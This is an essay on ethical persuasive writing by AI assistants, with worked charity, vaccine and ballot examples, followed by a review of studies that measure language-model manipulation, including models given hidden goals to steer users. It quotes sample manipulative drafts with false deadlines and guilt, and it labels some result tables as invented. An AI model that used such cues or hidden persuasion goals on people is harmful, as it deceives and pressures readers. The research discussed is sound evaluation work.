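The companies' rules and the law leave much to judgement, such as how typical a story's case has to be. An assistant can organise that judgement as seven questions, asked in order because the early answers affect the later ones. "Sam died on Tuesday" is a claim in a letter but not in a novel, so the assistant has to know which it is writing before it looks for false claims. It also needs the facts before it can tell whether grief or anger fits them.

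| Question | Change the draft if | Ask the user if | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text is it? | Readers could take fiction for fact | The request could mean a story or a true account | The user wants to pass fiction off as fact |
| What does it assert as true, and about whom? | A claim is wrong or has no support | Only the user knows the facts, or whether the person agreed | The text depends on a claim the user knows is false |
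| Does the feeling fit? | The wording goes beyond the facts | The feeling depends on a fact the request leaves out | The aim is to frighten or shame people over something untrue |
| Is the case typical? | The draft omits a known rate that readers need | The user may know how common such cases are | The user wants a rare case to pass for a common one |
| What will readers know? | The draft omits the sponsor or the word "fiction" | It is unclear who will sign or publish it | It works only if readers never learn who is behind it |
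| Who are the readers? | A line puts unfair pressure on ordinary readers | The request hints at grieving or very young readers | The user has picked people because they are easy to pressure |
| What happens if it succeeds? | The action wouldn't do what the text implies | It is unclear where the money or the votes will go | Success would seriously harm someone |

If the assistant can fix a fault with what it already knows, it changes the draft and says so. If the fix depends on something only the user knows, it asks. If no honest version would do what the user wants, it refuses, though it can limit the refusal to that part and offer the closest alternative it is willing to write.

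Users shouldn't have to answer seven questions to get a page of prose. For most fiction requests, the first question is enough. For a letter or a testimonial, the assistant can usually write a draft with marked gaps for the missing facts and ask about whatever would change it most.

### The charity letter

If the assistant wrote the fundraiser's letter from her request alone, and wrote it badly, it might produce this:

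> Little Amina has only days left. Unless you send £20 by Friday she will die, and you will know that you could have saved her.

The assistant has made all of this up, so it has to ask the fundraiser for the facts. Suppose she replies that the girl is real and now well, that her parents agree as long as the charity changes her name, that the charity has already paid for her treatment, and that about eight in ten of the children it treats recover as she did. She adds something the girl's mother told her about the stairs at home. The assistant can then write:

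> In March, Amina stopped racing her brother up the stairs, and by April she was asking us to carry her. She is well again, and last week she beat him to the top. About eight in ten children we treat recover as she has. Your £20 will help us treat the next child.

The line still needs to be changed to "asking her mother to carry her", because "us" makes the charity sound like the family. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in a warm paragraph, which is a reason to check the claims again after improving the style.

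The revised appeal leaves out the deadline and the approaching death because they were false. The detail about the stairs serves the same purpose by showing a particular child getting weaker, and it is true. The accusation at the end blamed donors for an illness they had not caused and could not have cured with £20, so the revision replaces it with a reason to give. Donors can see from the recovery rate how typical Amina is, and from "the next one" where their money goes. If all four thousand people on the mailing list gave £20, the charity would receive £80,000, none of which Amina needs. A line below the signature should say that the charity has changed her name.

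British fundraisers already work under similar rules. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) has no legal force, but the regulator investigates complaints under it and usually publishes its findings when a charity has broken it. The code forbids misleading donors by leaving out information or exaggerating details. It gives the example of claiming that a donation will help a particular child when the charity may spend it on something else. Fundraisers must have evidence for any claim that donors are likely to take literally, including implied claims. They need clear and informed permission from anyone a reader could identify from a case study, and they must say if they have changed any details.

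The code is less clear about typical cases and guilt. Case studies must be "representative of real situations", which could mean that most cases are like them or only that some are. The rule that mentions guilt applies to enclosures, the small items charities send with a letter, so a sentence that shames the reader would have to be judged under the broader ban on undue pressure. Shocking images and claims are allowed, with a warning, provided the charity isn't using them merely to attract attention, which is close to requiring that the shock fit the facts.

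The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* recommends that charities keep information that isn't already public out of prompts to publicly available AI tools. This conflicts with the assistant's questions about a sick child's history, but without those details the assistant will tend to invent them. The assistant can solve this by leaving gaps, such as "[something Amina stopped being able to do]", for the fundraiser to fill in on her own computer. The guidance also asks that a person check AI-written content for accuracy and fairness before the charity uses it, and that charities disclose more about their use of AI when the risk of misleading donors is greater. That risk is low for a letter whose facts all came from the family, but it would be high for an AI-generated photograph of "Amina".

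Some charities use such pictures anyway. In *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, Bracegirdle (2026) asked charities' communications teams about them and found that small organisations in particular used them regularly. Researchers at the University of East Anglia studied 171 AI-generated images from 17 large organisations, along with more than 400 public comments on them. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) reports that fewer than one comment in five was about the cause. The rest debated whether the pictures were real or criticised their quality. Online commenters may not be typical donors, and comments don't show what anyone gave. Still, a fundraiser who wants readers to think about sick children has reason to avoid a picture that makes them think about how it was made.

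### The vaccination story

If there is any sign that the story about a mother who changes her mind will be shared outside the conversation, the assistant should ask who will read it. A handout for every family in a school district needs different care from a story that a novelist keeps private.

In February 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay much like the handout. Its staff writer Elizabeth Bruenig wrote in the second person about a mother whose two unvaccinated children catch measles after a birthday party. One of them dies. Bruenig had interviewed doctors, but she invented the family. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Atlantic's essay about measles was gut-wrenching. Some readers feel deceived* (2026) reports that the media ethicist Kelly McBride spent a weekend telling friends about it as Bruenig's own experience. A former communications director of the World Health Organization publicly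 thanked Bruenig for sharing her family's ordeal. Editors added a note at the end only after publication, and it mentioned reporting and interviews with physicians but didn't say that the family was imaginary.

The magazine's executive editor replied that most readers understand that "you" in such a piece is a device. Bruenig called it a hypothetical account of a real phenomenon, and said her job was to tell the truth whether or not it persuaded anyone. That is a reasonable defence of the writing, but it doesn't justify the labelling. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who edits the journal *Vaccine*, thought the science was sound but worried that the confusion would reduce trust. The physician Rachael Bedard pointed out that people who oppose vaccines often already think the liberal media lies about measles.

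Columbia Journalism Review's *What We Need to Know* (2026) argues that adding one word, "imagine," near the top would have prevented much of the confusion without weakening the piece. Nobody tested that on Bruenig's readers, but a fiction label had no consistent effect on Green and Brock's readers. Nieman Storyboard's *Tricky questions with using second person in storytelling* (2026) notes that people share such pieces as a headline and a link, without the context that would tell readers what they are. A label is therefore most likely to stay with the story if it is in the first line.

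In *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, Dahlstrom and Ho (2012) proposed three questions that fit this request well: whether the purpose is comprehension or persuasion, how accurate the story has to be, and whether to use a story at all.

On accuracy, they distinguish three qualities that a writer can easily confuse. A story can match the real world (external realism), keep to its own rules (narrative realism), and be representative of what usually happens. In their example, a person skips a vaccine and develops polio. Every event could be medically correct, and the story would still show the worst case instead of the likely one. They leave open whether a writer is sometimes justified in choosing an extreme example. The list of seven questions is a little stricter. Under it, the writer may keep the extreme case, but readers should be able to find out how rare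 it is.

For the criterion of purpose, Dahlstrom and Ho borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. In "tornado politics" everyone wants the same outcome and needs to know how to reach it, while in "abortion politics" people disagree about values that science can't settle. They think persuasion is easier to justify in tornado politics. The debate over measles vaccination has some of both. Almost every parent wants to keep a child out of hospital, but parents disagree about whether the state should compel them to vaccinate. A story that argues for compulsion therefore needs more caution than one about a mother's own choice.

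One of their sub-questions is "Can I justify manipulating my audience?" They ask it partly because they believe stories persuade much less once the audience notices the intent. Later evidence is mixed. *Prosocial Storytelling* (Kadastik, Sadowski and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which stating the intent seemed to hinder persuasion and another, on immigration policy, in which it made little or no measurable difference. Kadastik and colleagues recommend being as open as possible about a story's goals. A health department may therefore lose little by printing its name at the top.

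Dahlstrom and Ho also ask whether other people in the debate will be telling stories, because scientists who refuse to may be giving their opponents an advantage. An assistant that replaces every story with a leaflet could put its users at the same disadvantage. But stories' average advantage over plain messages looks small, so it is only a weak reason to use them.

Suppose a health department wants the mother to accept vaccines, and will label the piece as a short story. An unfair version of its main scene might run:

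> "One in five children with measles ends up like this," Dr Osei said, "and a mother who really loved him would have brought him to me a year ago." Nora watched the line on the monitor go flat and knew that she had killed her son.

A fair version keeps the hospital room:

> "About one in a thousand children with measles gets this swelling in the brain," Dr Osei said. "About four in ten thousand have a seizure from the fever after the vaccine. It's frightening, but it passes." Nora had spent a year reading about the seizures. She held Sam's foot through the blanket, because it was the only part of him without a tube, and tried to remember whether she had ever read about the swelling.

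The false figure is the most important change, and an assistant could easily make this kind of error. According to the CDC's *Measles Symptoms and Complications*, about one in five unvaccinated Americans who catch measles is hospitalized, but only about one child in a thousand with measles develops encephalitis, the brain swelling that Sam has. The hospitalization figure also needs care, because CIDRAP's *US nears 2,000 measles cases as scientists note brain inflammation* (2026) puts the share of American measles patients hospitalized at 6% so far that year and 11% the year before. A writer who wants to alarm readers will prefer the 20% figure and can cite the CDC for it.

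The scene includes the vaccine's risk because Nora has been afraid of it. The figure for seizures comes from the Association of Health Care Journalists and applies to children vaccinated at 12 to 15 months. The seizures have no long-term effects. But Dr Osei's two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one applies to children who already have measles and the other to every child who gets the vaccine. The United States had 2,288 confirmed cases in 2025, so most unvaccinated children did not catch it. The comparison is reasonable if the story takes place during a local outbreak. Otherwise, Dr Osei should also discuss how likely Sam was to catch measles and explain that this depends on how many of his neighbours' children are vaccinated.

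The doctor no longer tells Nora that she didn't love her son. Readers trust Dr Osei, so they would take the accusation as the story's judgment on every parent who has hesitated. Nora could still accuse herself, as a mother in her position probably would. The flat line is gone too, though a writer could still choose to have Sam die. The CDC estimates that one to three of every thousand infected children die, but a story doesn't have to end with the most common outcome.

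The children's author Roald Dahl did most of this with a true story in *Measles*, a letter from 1986. His seven-year-old daughter Olivia seemed to be recovering. He was sitting on her bed, making animals out of pipe cleaners, when he noticed that she couldn't control her fingers. Twelve hours later she was dead. Dahl then told parents plainly that he wanted them to vaccinate, and gave the odds of harm with and without the vaccine. He expected about 20 deaths in 100,000 British cases, a much lower rate than the CDC's, but the lower figure doesn't weaken the letter. An assistant helping him might have questioned the passage that blamed parents' refusals on "obstinacy or ignorance or fear" and called failing to immunise a child almost a crime, because a frightened parent may stop reading there. But Dahl was writing in his own name about his own daughter, so the decision to keep the passage should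 have been his.

The mother could also come to refuse vaccines after her child has one of those seizures, and the story could follow her fear closely enough for readers to understand why statistics don't persuade her. An assistant should write that story as willingly as the other, with the same care about what the doctor says. It should refuse to help a group present an invented vaccine death to parents as a true account. If a group wants labelled fiction to talk parents out of vaccinating, the assistant probably can't write it honestly. The evidence supports vaccination, so readers who learned the real rates would have little reason to make the mother's choice. The assistant can offer to write the story with those rates included.

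### The ballot testimonial

Suppose the measure would limit nurses to five patients each. An assistant that didn't ask whether the nurse exists might write:

> I have been a nurse for nineteen years, and last winter a man died because I had eleven patients. This happens every night in every hospital in the state. Vote no, and the next death is on your conscience.

If the user is the nurse, or can reach her, the assistant can ask what she saw and write from her answers:

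> On 9 January I had eleven patients, and I reached one of them too late and had to tell his wife. Most nights I have seven, and I'm voting yes because the measure would limit us to five. The Yes campaign asked me for my story, and an AI assistant helped me with the wording.

The nurse knows that she came too late, but she may not know that the man would have lived if she had come sooner, so the fair version leaves that claim out. It also replaces "every hospital in the state" with her own ward on most nights, which she does know about, and the comparison shows that eleven was unusual. Telling voters that they will be guilty of a death if they vote no is unfair, because they may have decent reasons to do so, such as concern that a small hospital might close beds if it can't hire. The last sentence identifies who recruited her. Before she signs, the assistant should ask her to change anything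 she wouldn't say aloud to a colleague, because most people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues accepted AI drafts without editing them.

If there is no nurse, the assistant should refuse to write the testimonial, however good the measure is. An advertisement from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York used AI-generated people to represent his opponent's supporters. An article from Santa Clara University argues that presenting generated people as real damages voters' ability to tell fact from propaganda, even if the campaign sincerely believed the supporters were like that. An invented nurse would do the same damage, even though the people campaigning for the measure believe in it.

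The assistant can still help by writing the campaign's case under the campaign's own name, or a page of questions to send to real nurses, whose answers would probably be better than anything it could invent. It can also write an openly imaginary scene that begins "Imagine a nurse with eleven patients". Campaigns already have plenty of experience with invented scenes. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters* (Amos, 2026) puts their national spending on computer-generated images at over $137 million.

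Labeling the scene doesn't remove every concern, however. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that an advertisement's emotional effect can persist even when voters know it is synthetic. O'Connor's example is a public figure shown doing something bad, whereas an imaginary nurse has no reputation to lose. But voters angered by the imaginary ward could become angry at real hospitals, so the scene should resemble real wards, and the campaign should be able to say how often a nurse has eleven patients.

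### Four hard cases

**A novel with a manipulative narrator.** A novelist wants a charming man to tell the story of his marriage so persuasively that readers side with him for a hundred pages before they notice what he is doing to his wife. The assistant should make him as persuasive as the novelist wants. Readers of a novel know that a narrator can lie, and the book can show how such men succeed only if his guilt trips and half-truths are convincing, as Iago's lies are to Othello.

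The narrator doesn't need a chapter where someone corrects him, either. Readers can infer the truth from a bruise he explains too quickly. The assistant should pay attention only to claims that readers might act on outside the book, such as a wrong dose of a real drug that nothing in the plot calls into question. The answer would also change if the user asked for one of the husband's letters with a real woman's name and address in it, because the assistant would then be writing to her.

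**Propaganda for a history class.** A teacher wants text for a 1917-style poster that shames young men into enlisting. The text has to use unfair pressure because the students are supposed to recognise it. They will know they are reading propaganda, and the teacher will be there to discuss it.

The risk is that the text leaves the classroom, since a student could easily photograph the poster and post it. Angie Holan of the International Fact-Checking Network says in a Texas Tribune article (2026) that many people mistake parody for the real thing because they scroll quickly and miss the clues. The assistant should therefore put "Classroom exercise" inside the text as well as above it. It could also add margin notes naming each technique, which would make the poster a better lesson too.

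Propaganda against a group that people still hate is different, because a new antisemitic leaflet realistic enough to illustrate past propaganda would also work on readers today. Archives already hold many real leaflets with a known date, author and history, and an annotated original would show a teacher everything the assistant's version could, and show it better. The assistant should suggest an original and offer to annotate it. If the teacher wants students to compare techniques, the assistant should write propaganda about an invented country.

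**A story to change the user's own habits.** A smoker asks for a story that will frighten her into quitting, about a woman with her job, children and cough. Unlike Quan and colleagues' readers, who didn't know that someone had tailored their stories to them, she asked for the tailoring. The assistant can therefore use everything she has said and make the story as frightening as the facts allow. Blunt descriptions of an oxygen tube, or of a daughter who has stopped asking her mother to come for walks, fit her request.

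The smoker's agreement to be frightened doesn't extend to being misinformed. If the story's doctor gives the character's chances of surviving lung cancer, the figure should be right, because the smoker may remember it when she decides whether to see her own doctor. The story should also include something she can do tomorrow, since fear appeals work better with such advice. If she asks instead for a story that will disgust her with her own body so that she eats less, the assistant should find out more before writing. Someone with an eating disorder might make the same request, and a story that succeeded in making her eat less would harm her.

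**A good cause and an exaggerated story.** A charity that distributes mosquito nets asks the assistant to say that a village lost thirty children to malaria last year, when it lost three. The director argues that the larger number will raise more money, that nets save lives, and that no donor will be worse off. Dahlstrom and Ho describe two classic responses, that of a utilitarian, who would accept a manipulative story if it did more good than harm, and that of a follower of Kant, who would never accept one.

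The usual practical reply is that lies are discovered and lose more money than they raise. Whether that is true depends on the amounts and the chance of discovery. Suppose the exaggeration raises an extra £8,000, and discovery would cost the charity £20,000 in lost donations. On those figures alone, the lie makes money on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%, and the director may well think it is.

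This sum leaves out the harm to other people. Donors have limited budgets, so some of the extra £8,000 would have gone to charities that reported their deaths accurately. If those charities respond by exaggerating too, donors can no longer tell where their money is needed most, and the neediest villages suffer. The assistant is also in a worse position than the director to make an exception, because it can't check that the nets arrive, and people raising money for useless or fraudulent causes will make the same argument. It should refuse to claim thirty deaths and write about the three. Three deaths in one village are already a good reason to buy nets, and one of the three was a schoolgirl whose mother may be willing to talk about her.

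A fundraising letter is unlike a case in which a lie would certainly prevent a massacre, where few people would insist on the truth.

### Would the list condemn *Uncle Tom's Cabin*?

The strongest objection to the list is that it would have made some of the best moral writing worse. Harriet Beecher Stowe published *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1852 to turn Americans against slavery. She gave readers a saintly victim, a monstrous owner and a dying child, and asked mothers directly to imagine losing their own children. A cautious assistant might have asked whether Simon Legree, who has Tom beaten to death, was a typical slaveholder. It might have suggested a milder one, with a note on average conditions, and the book would have been worse and done less good.

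The objection also concerns who counts as a well-informed reader. One criterion on the list is whether such a reader would think the feeling fits, but many educated Americans in 1852 would have called Stowe's indignation hysterical. An assistant that bases its idea of a well-informed reader on prevailing opinions will tone down the writing that shows those opinions to be wrong.

Part of the answer lies in the first criterion on the list, the kind of text. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is a novel, so Stowe could invent Tom and Legree without deceiving anyone. But she also claimed that slavery was really as the novel depicted it, and in 1853 she published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a book of laws, court cases, newspaper advertisements and testimony, as evidence.

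Stowe also used Legree to show what the law allowed rather than how most owners behaved, so the complaint about him is misplaced. She included kinder owners, and Tom ends up with Legree because one of them gets into debt and another dies. She argued that the law left an enslaved person's life at the mercy of whoever owned him, and one Legree is enough to show what that meant. An extreme case can be the right one when a story is about what a system permits.

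Readers can object to a particular choice in a novel even though the novelist can't avoid choosing. Some defenders of art would say that because all writers select and heighten, no selection can count against a writer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to a similar argument about nudges. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

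Critics have objected to some of Stowe's claims in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. The narrator states as a fact about real people that Africans are by nature home-loving and not daring. An assistant applying the criteria would question that claim, because it is false, but would not object to the scene of Tom's death. James Baldwin attacked the whole book in 1949 for its sentimentality, which he considered a form of dishonesty. He may have been right about it as literature, but its sentimentality about Tom doesn't make it wrong about slavery.

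The worry about prevailing opinion is harder to answer. In principle the list compares a feeling with the facts, and the facts of slavery supported Stowe's indignation, not her neighbours' calm. But an assistant learns much of what it knows from what people have written, and it may share their blind spots without being able to notice them. The safest policy is for it to insist on factual corrections but only mention its doubts about whether readers should care so much. A writer who thinks the public is wrong about factory farming or prisons could then get her figures checked and keep her anger. This policy will let some unfair anger through, but an assistant that tried to stop all of it would probably also stop justified anger like Stowe's.

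## Testing drafts and models for manipulation

An assistant checking its own draft may miss a fault for the same reason it made it. Researchers have tried to measure manipulation from outside the model by counting suspicious features in what models write and by studying how the writing affects people.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Much of this work builds on a taxonomy from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The taxonomy sorts AI persuasion by mechanism, meaning the way a message influences someone, and distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome.

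A donor who reads the charity letter with the false Friday deadline and keeps her money has still suffered a process harm, because the letter was written to get round her judgement. If she gives away money she needed for rent, she also suffers an outcome harm. A developer can look for process harms before releasing a model by reading what the model writes, but outcome harms depend on who reads it.

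Evaluators measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues such as false urgency or induced guilt, and efficacy, which is how far its output changes what people believe or do.

### Nine experiments with Gemini

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model from 2025. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

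About a third of the participants read a set of static cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The cards and chats all promoted one side, such as opposing police use of live facial recognition or choosing the riskier of two investment funds. Under "explicit steering", Gemini had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", it had the goal and instructions that didn't mention cues and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

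Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a view as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the text argued for. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. Participants could then give up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign, invest in their chosen fund or try their chosen food supplement. The campaigns, funds and supplements were all invented, which participants learned in a debriefing.

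| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25*) | 15% (1.25*) |
| Finance: choice flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
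| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79*) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04*) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02*) | 11% (1.16*) |

The figures in brackets are odds ratios, and an asterisk marks a difference from the cards that could be due to chance. For example, 316 people strengthened their investment choice under explicit steering and 328 did not, while with the cards 99 did and 489 did not. The odds of strengthening the choice were therefore 4.76 times as high under explicit steering as with the cards.

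Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where non-explicit steering did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Participants found the health chats repetitive and less helpful, perhaps because the model's safeguards made it cautious. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive. Results in India also differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants strengthened their views on policy less often but committed money more often.

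These figures measure more than manipulation. Unlike the cards, a chat can answer questions, so some people may have moved their money because they understood the funds better. The experiments also had no group in which Gemini argued openly for one side without a hidden goal, so they can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion in a chat. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for a similar reason.

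### Frequent cues and changed minds

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the policy chats for eight cues from the 2024 taxonomy. These were guilt, fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their own perceptions and making them doubt other sources of information. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when it had a hidden goal but was not asked to use the cues.

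In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues compared with non-explicit steering, but made little difference to what people did. Among opposed participants, 49% flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and none of the four outcomes differed reliably between the two. Across all three subjects, three of twelve comparisons showed a reliable difference, two of them in health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so it is unknown whether extra cues explain those three differences.

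People were less likely to be persuaded in chats where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in chats where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. This doesn't show that fear backfires, because Gemini may have used fear mostly on people who were already resisting. The large meta-analysis of fear appeals found that they work on average.

A developer therefore can't conclude from a low count of manipulative cues that a model won't change minds. The cues are still a problem when they persuade no one, since an invented deadline is false even if every donor ignores it.

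### Simulated users and everyday advice

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the participants. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as advising a cautious retiree on savings. Each model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o also scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

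Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so manipulation doesn't simply rise with ability. Flattery and feigned neutrality were among the most common strategies. Faked authority and fabricated facts were rarer, but each extra point for them was associated with a much larger drop in the user's resistance. If real people respond the same way, a tally that weights every cue equally will be misleading.

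Simulated users may not respond the way real people do. Yue and colleagues told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model hit a weak spot, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. That design partly explains the very strong negative correlation they found between the two (−0.89). Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. In Akbulut and colleagues' tests, cue rates were more than twice as high with simulated users as with real participants.

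*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studies real people asking everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Its taxonomy, PUPPET, separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. The first depends on how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets one person. The second depends partly on whom the hidden incentive benefits. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK talked to GPT-4o, which had a harmful hidden incentive, a benevolent one or none, depending on the condition. With a harmful incentive, the odds that people shifted towards the harmful belief were about twice as high.

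Shen and colleagues then ran the prompts from four earlier detection frameworks on these conversations. Only one of the scores, a simple rating of overall persuasiveness, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

They also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, which is also the average error from always predicting no change. The best model was off by 14.3 points, and the other three did about as well as the no-change guess. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but with errors this large, asking a model how readers will react is a poor substitute for asking readers.

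### One model, several tasks

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) used tasks with a known right answer so that they didn't need judges. In one, the model sells a product and has a record of its defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program compares the replies with the record. Other tasks included bargaining, debating and sorting a user's email, and there were 13,590 scenarios across all the tasks.

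The researchers ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, though they would be similar if manipulativeness were a stable trait. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Six models are few for a ranking, but these results give no sign that one test can certify a model for every use. For example, a low score in bargaining is little help in predicting how the model would write a fundraising letter.

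The conditions that encouraged manipulation also varied by task. In tasks about future conduct, such as whether to contribute to a shared fund, instructions and rewards mattered most. In tasks about facts, the models misled people mainly when the truth hurt their case, as with a defective product. If this carries over to writing, an assistant's letter needs the closest checking when the charity's record is weak.

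### How well judges agree with people

An automated judge of manipulation is useful only to the extent that it agrees with careful human readers. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, needed a reliable judge for a chat window that labels manipulative tactics as they happen. Among 488 Americans talking to a manipulative chatbot, those who saw the labels shifted 78% less towards its hidden aim. But the labels came from the chatbot's plans, because the researchers had tried and failed to detect tactics from the text.

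The table gives agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, except where it gives percentages.

| Researchers | Agreement among people | Agreement between the judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | −0.05 (experts with laypeople, hard cases) | 95% accurate on clear cases, 57% on hard ones |
| Yue and colleagues | Scoring habits differed widely | 0.46, after adjusting for those habits |
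| Shen and colleagues | 0.61 on manipulation, 0.47 on the tactic | 0.57 |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

People also disagree about hard cases, which is unsurprising because philosophers have defined manipulation in at least eight ways. Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Yue and colleagues told their judge that one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation, and that it should not give zeros lightly. A judge with those instructions would find manipulation in most condolence letters. For now, such scores are probably best used to decide which drafts a person should read first.

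### Why these tools misread stories

Researchers designed these tools for conversation, in which a model adapts to what someone says, but a donor reading a letter doesn't reply. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they did not assess the use of models to write manipulative material for other people's campaigns. Manipulative charity letters and invented testimonials fall into this category.

A detector can flag a story as manipulative because of what its characters do. MentalManip, one of the frameworks Shen and colleagues tried, comes from film dialogue, so most of its examples show characters manipulating one another. A detector based on it would probably flag a scene in a novel where a charming husband tells his wife that her sister has always been jealous of her, even though the novelist isn't manipulating the reader.

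Storytelling can itself count as a sign of manipulation. PUPPET's 17 tactics include telling a specific, emotionally vivid story to persuade someone to act, as the honest letter about Amina does. Shen and colleagues treat a tactic as only one sign among several, but a program that counts tactics would count the story against the letter.

By contrast, Carol's story about a rare reaction to a stroke drug misleads readers if it leaves out how often the reaction occurs, yet it contains no guilt, threats or deadlines. A detector given only the text can't identify the missing fact. Nor can it detect that a campaign has picked the worst of forty nurses' stories.

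A judge would do better if given the relevant facts, told who is speaking to whom, and asked what readers would conclude about the real world. Developers could also change the facts, as with the "by Friday" letter, and run the model many times on each version. If, hypothetically, nine of twenty letters mentioned a deadline when the child had one, and eight of twenty did when the treatment was already paid for, the model would be adding deadlines with little regard to the facts. Developers could check this without a judge by searching the letters for a deadline and comparing the results with the fact sheet.

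### A three-arm test for one story

Someone planning to send one story to many people can test it on a few hundred first. Suppose an assistant has written Carol's story for a patients' website, including the sentence that about 1 in 200 people have a reaction like hers. A company that makes a rival drug is paying for the website.

The tester recruits people who don't take either drug and tells them all in one line that the drug prevents strokes and can cause a serious reaction. The tester then randomly assigns them to three groups. One group reads the story. Another reads a plain notice that gives the same facts, including the rate, but doesn't mention Carol. A control group reads something unrelated of the same length.

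Everyone then answers three questions:

1. How willing would you be to take this drug if your doctor prescribed it, from 0 to 100?
2. Out of 200 people who take it, how many have a serious reaction?
3. What do you think the writer was trying to achieve?

The third question has to come before the debrief, as it did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, because the debrief reveals the answer. In the debrief, people learn the correct rate, the name of the company, and that the writer went looking for a patient like Carol. They then rate their willingness again and say whether they object to the way the writer tried to influence them.

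Smith and colleagues calculated that a comparison of two groups needs about 130 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. That is about eight points on a scale like theirs. At the $14 an hour they paid, a five-minute test with three groups of 130 would cost about $455 plus the recruitment site's fees. Detecting a smaller effect would cost more because it takes more people. A difference of 0.17 standard deviations, the average advantage of stories over plain messages in one of the meta-analyses, would take about 540 people per group to detect.

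These results are invented:

| Measure | Story | Plain facts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take the drug | 41 | 58 | 62 |
| Put the reaction at 10 in 200 or more | 30% | 8% | 35% |
| Thought the text aimed to put patients off the drug | 22% | 18% | 2% |
| Willingness after the debrief | 55 | 60 | 63 |

The story lowered willingness by 17 points more than the plain notice, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five. Both texts contained the same facts, so the difference came from how the story presented them. The story's sentence giving the rate had little effect, since nearly a third of its readers greatly overestimated the risk, almost as many as in the group that was told nothing about the rate.

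After the debrief, story readers' willingness rose by 14 points and everyone else's by one or two. Much of the story's effect therefore seems to have depended on something its readers didn't know or hadn't taken in. It isn't clear from this test whether that was the rate, the search for Carol or the company's money, because the debrief revealed all three together. Revealing them one at a time, with a rating after each, would help separate their effects. Some readers may also have changed their answer because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

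The numbers also don't show that anyone meant to mislead. An honest writer could get the same results and would have the same reason to move the rate closer to the top and test again.

Other results, also invented, would call for other readings:

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness is 43 with the story and 44 with the plain facts; few errors | The facts put people off, and the story adds little | Whether both texts leave out something important, such as how many strokes the drug prevents |
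| Willingness is 48 with the story and 58 with the facts; few errors; 49 after the debrief | The story moves people further without misinforming them about the rate, and they stand by their answer | Whether it made a real risk vivid or left a fear that the facts can't shift |
| Willingness is 58 in both arms, but 30% of story readers get the rate badly wrong | The story misinforms people without changing their average willingness | Whether it pushed some readers up and others down |
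| Willingness is 44 with the story and 58 with the facts; 80% of story readers recognise the aim | The story works on people who can see its purpose | Whether the pressure is fair, since guilt trips also work in the open |

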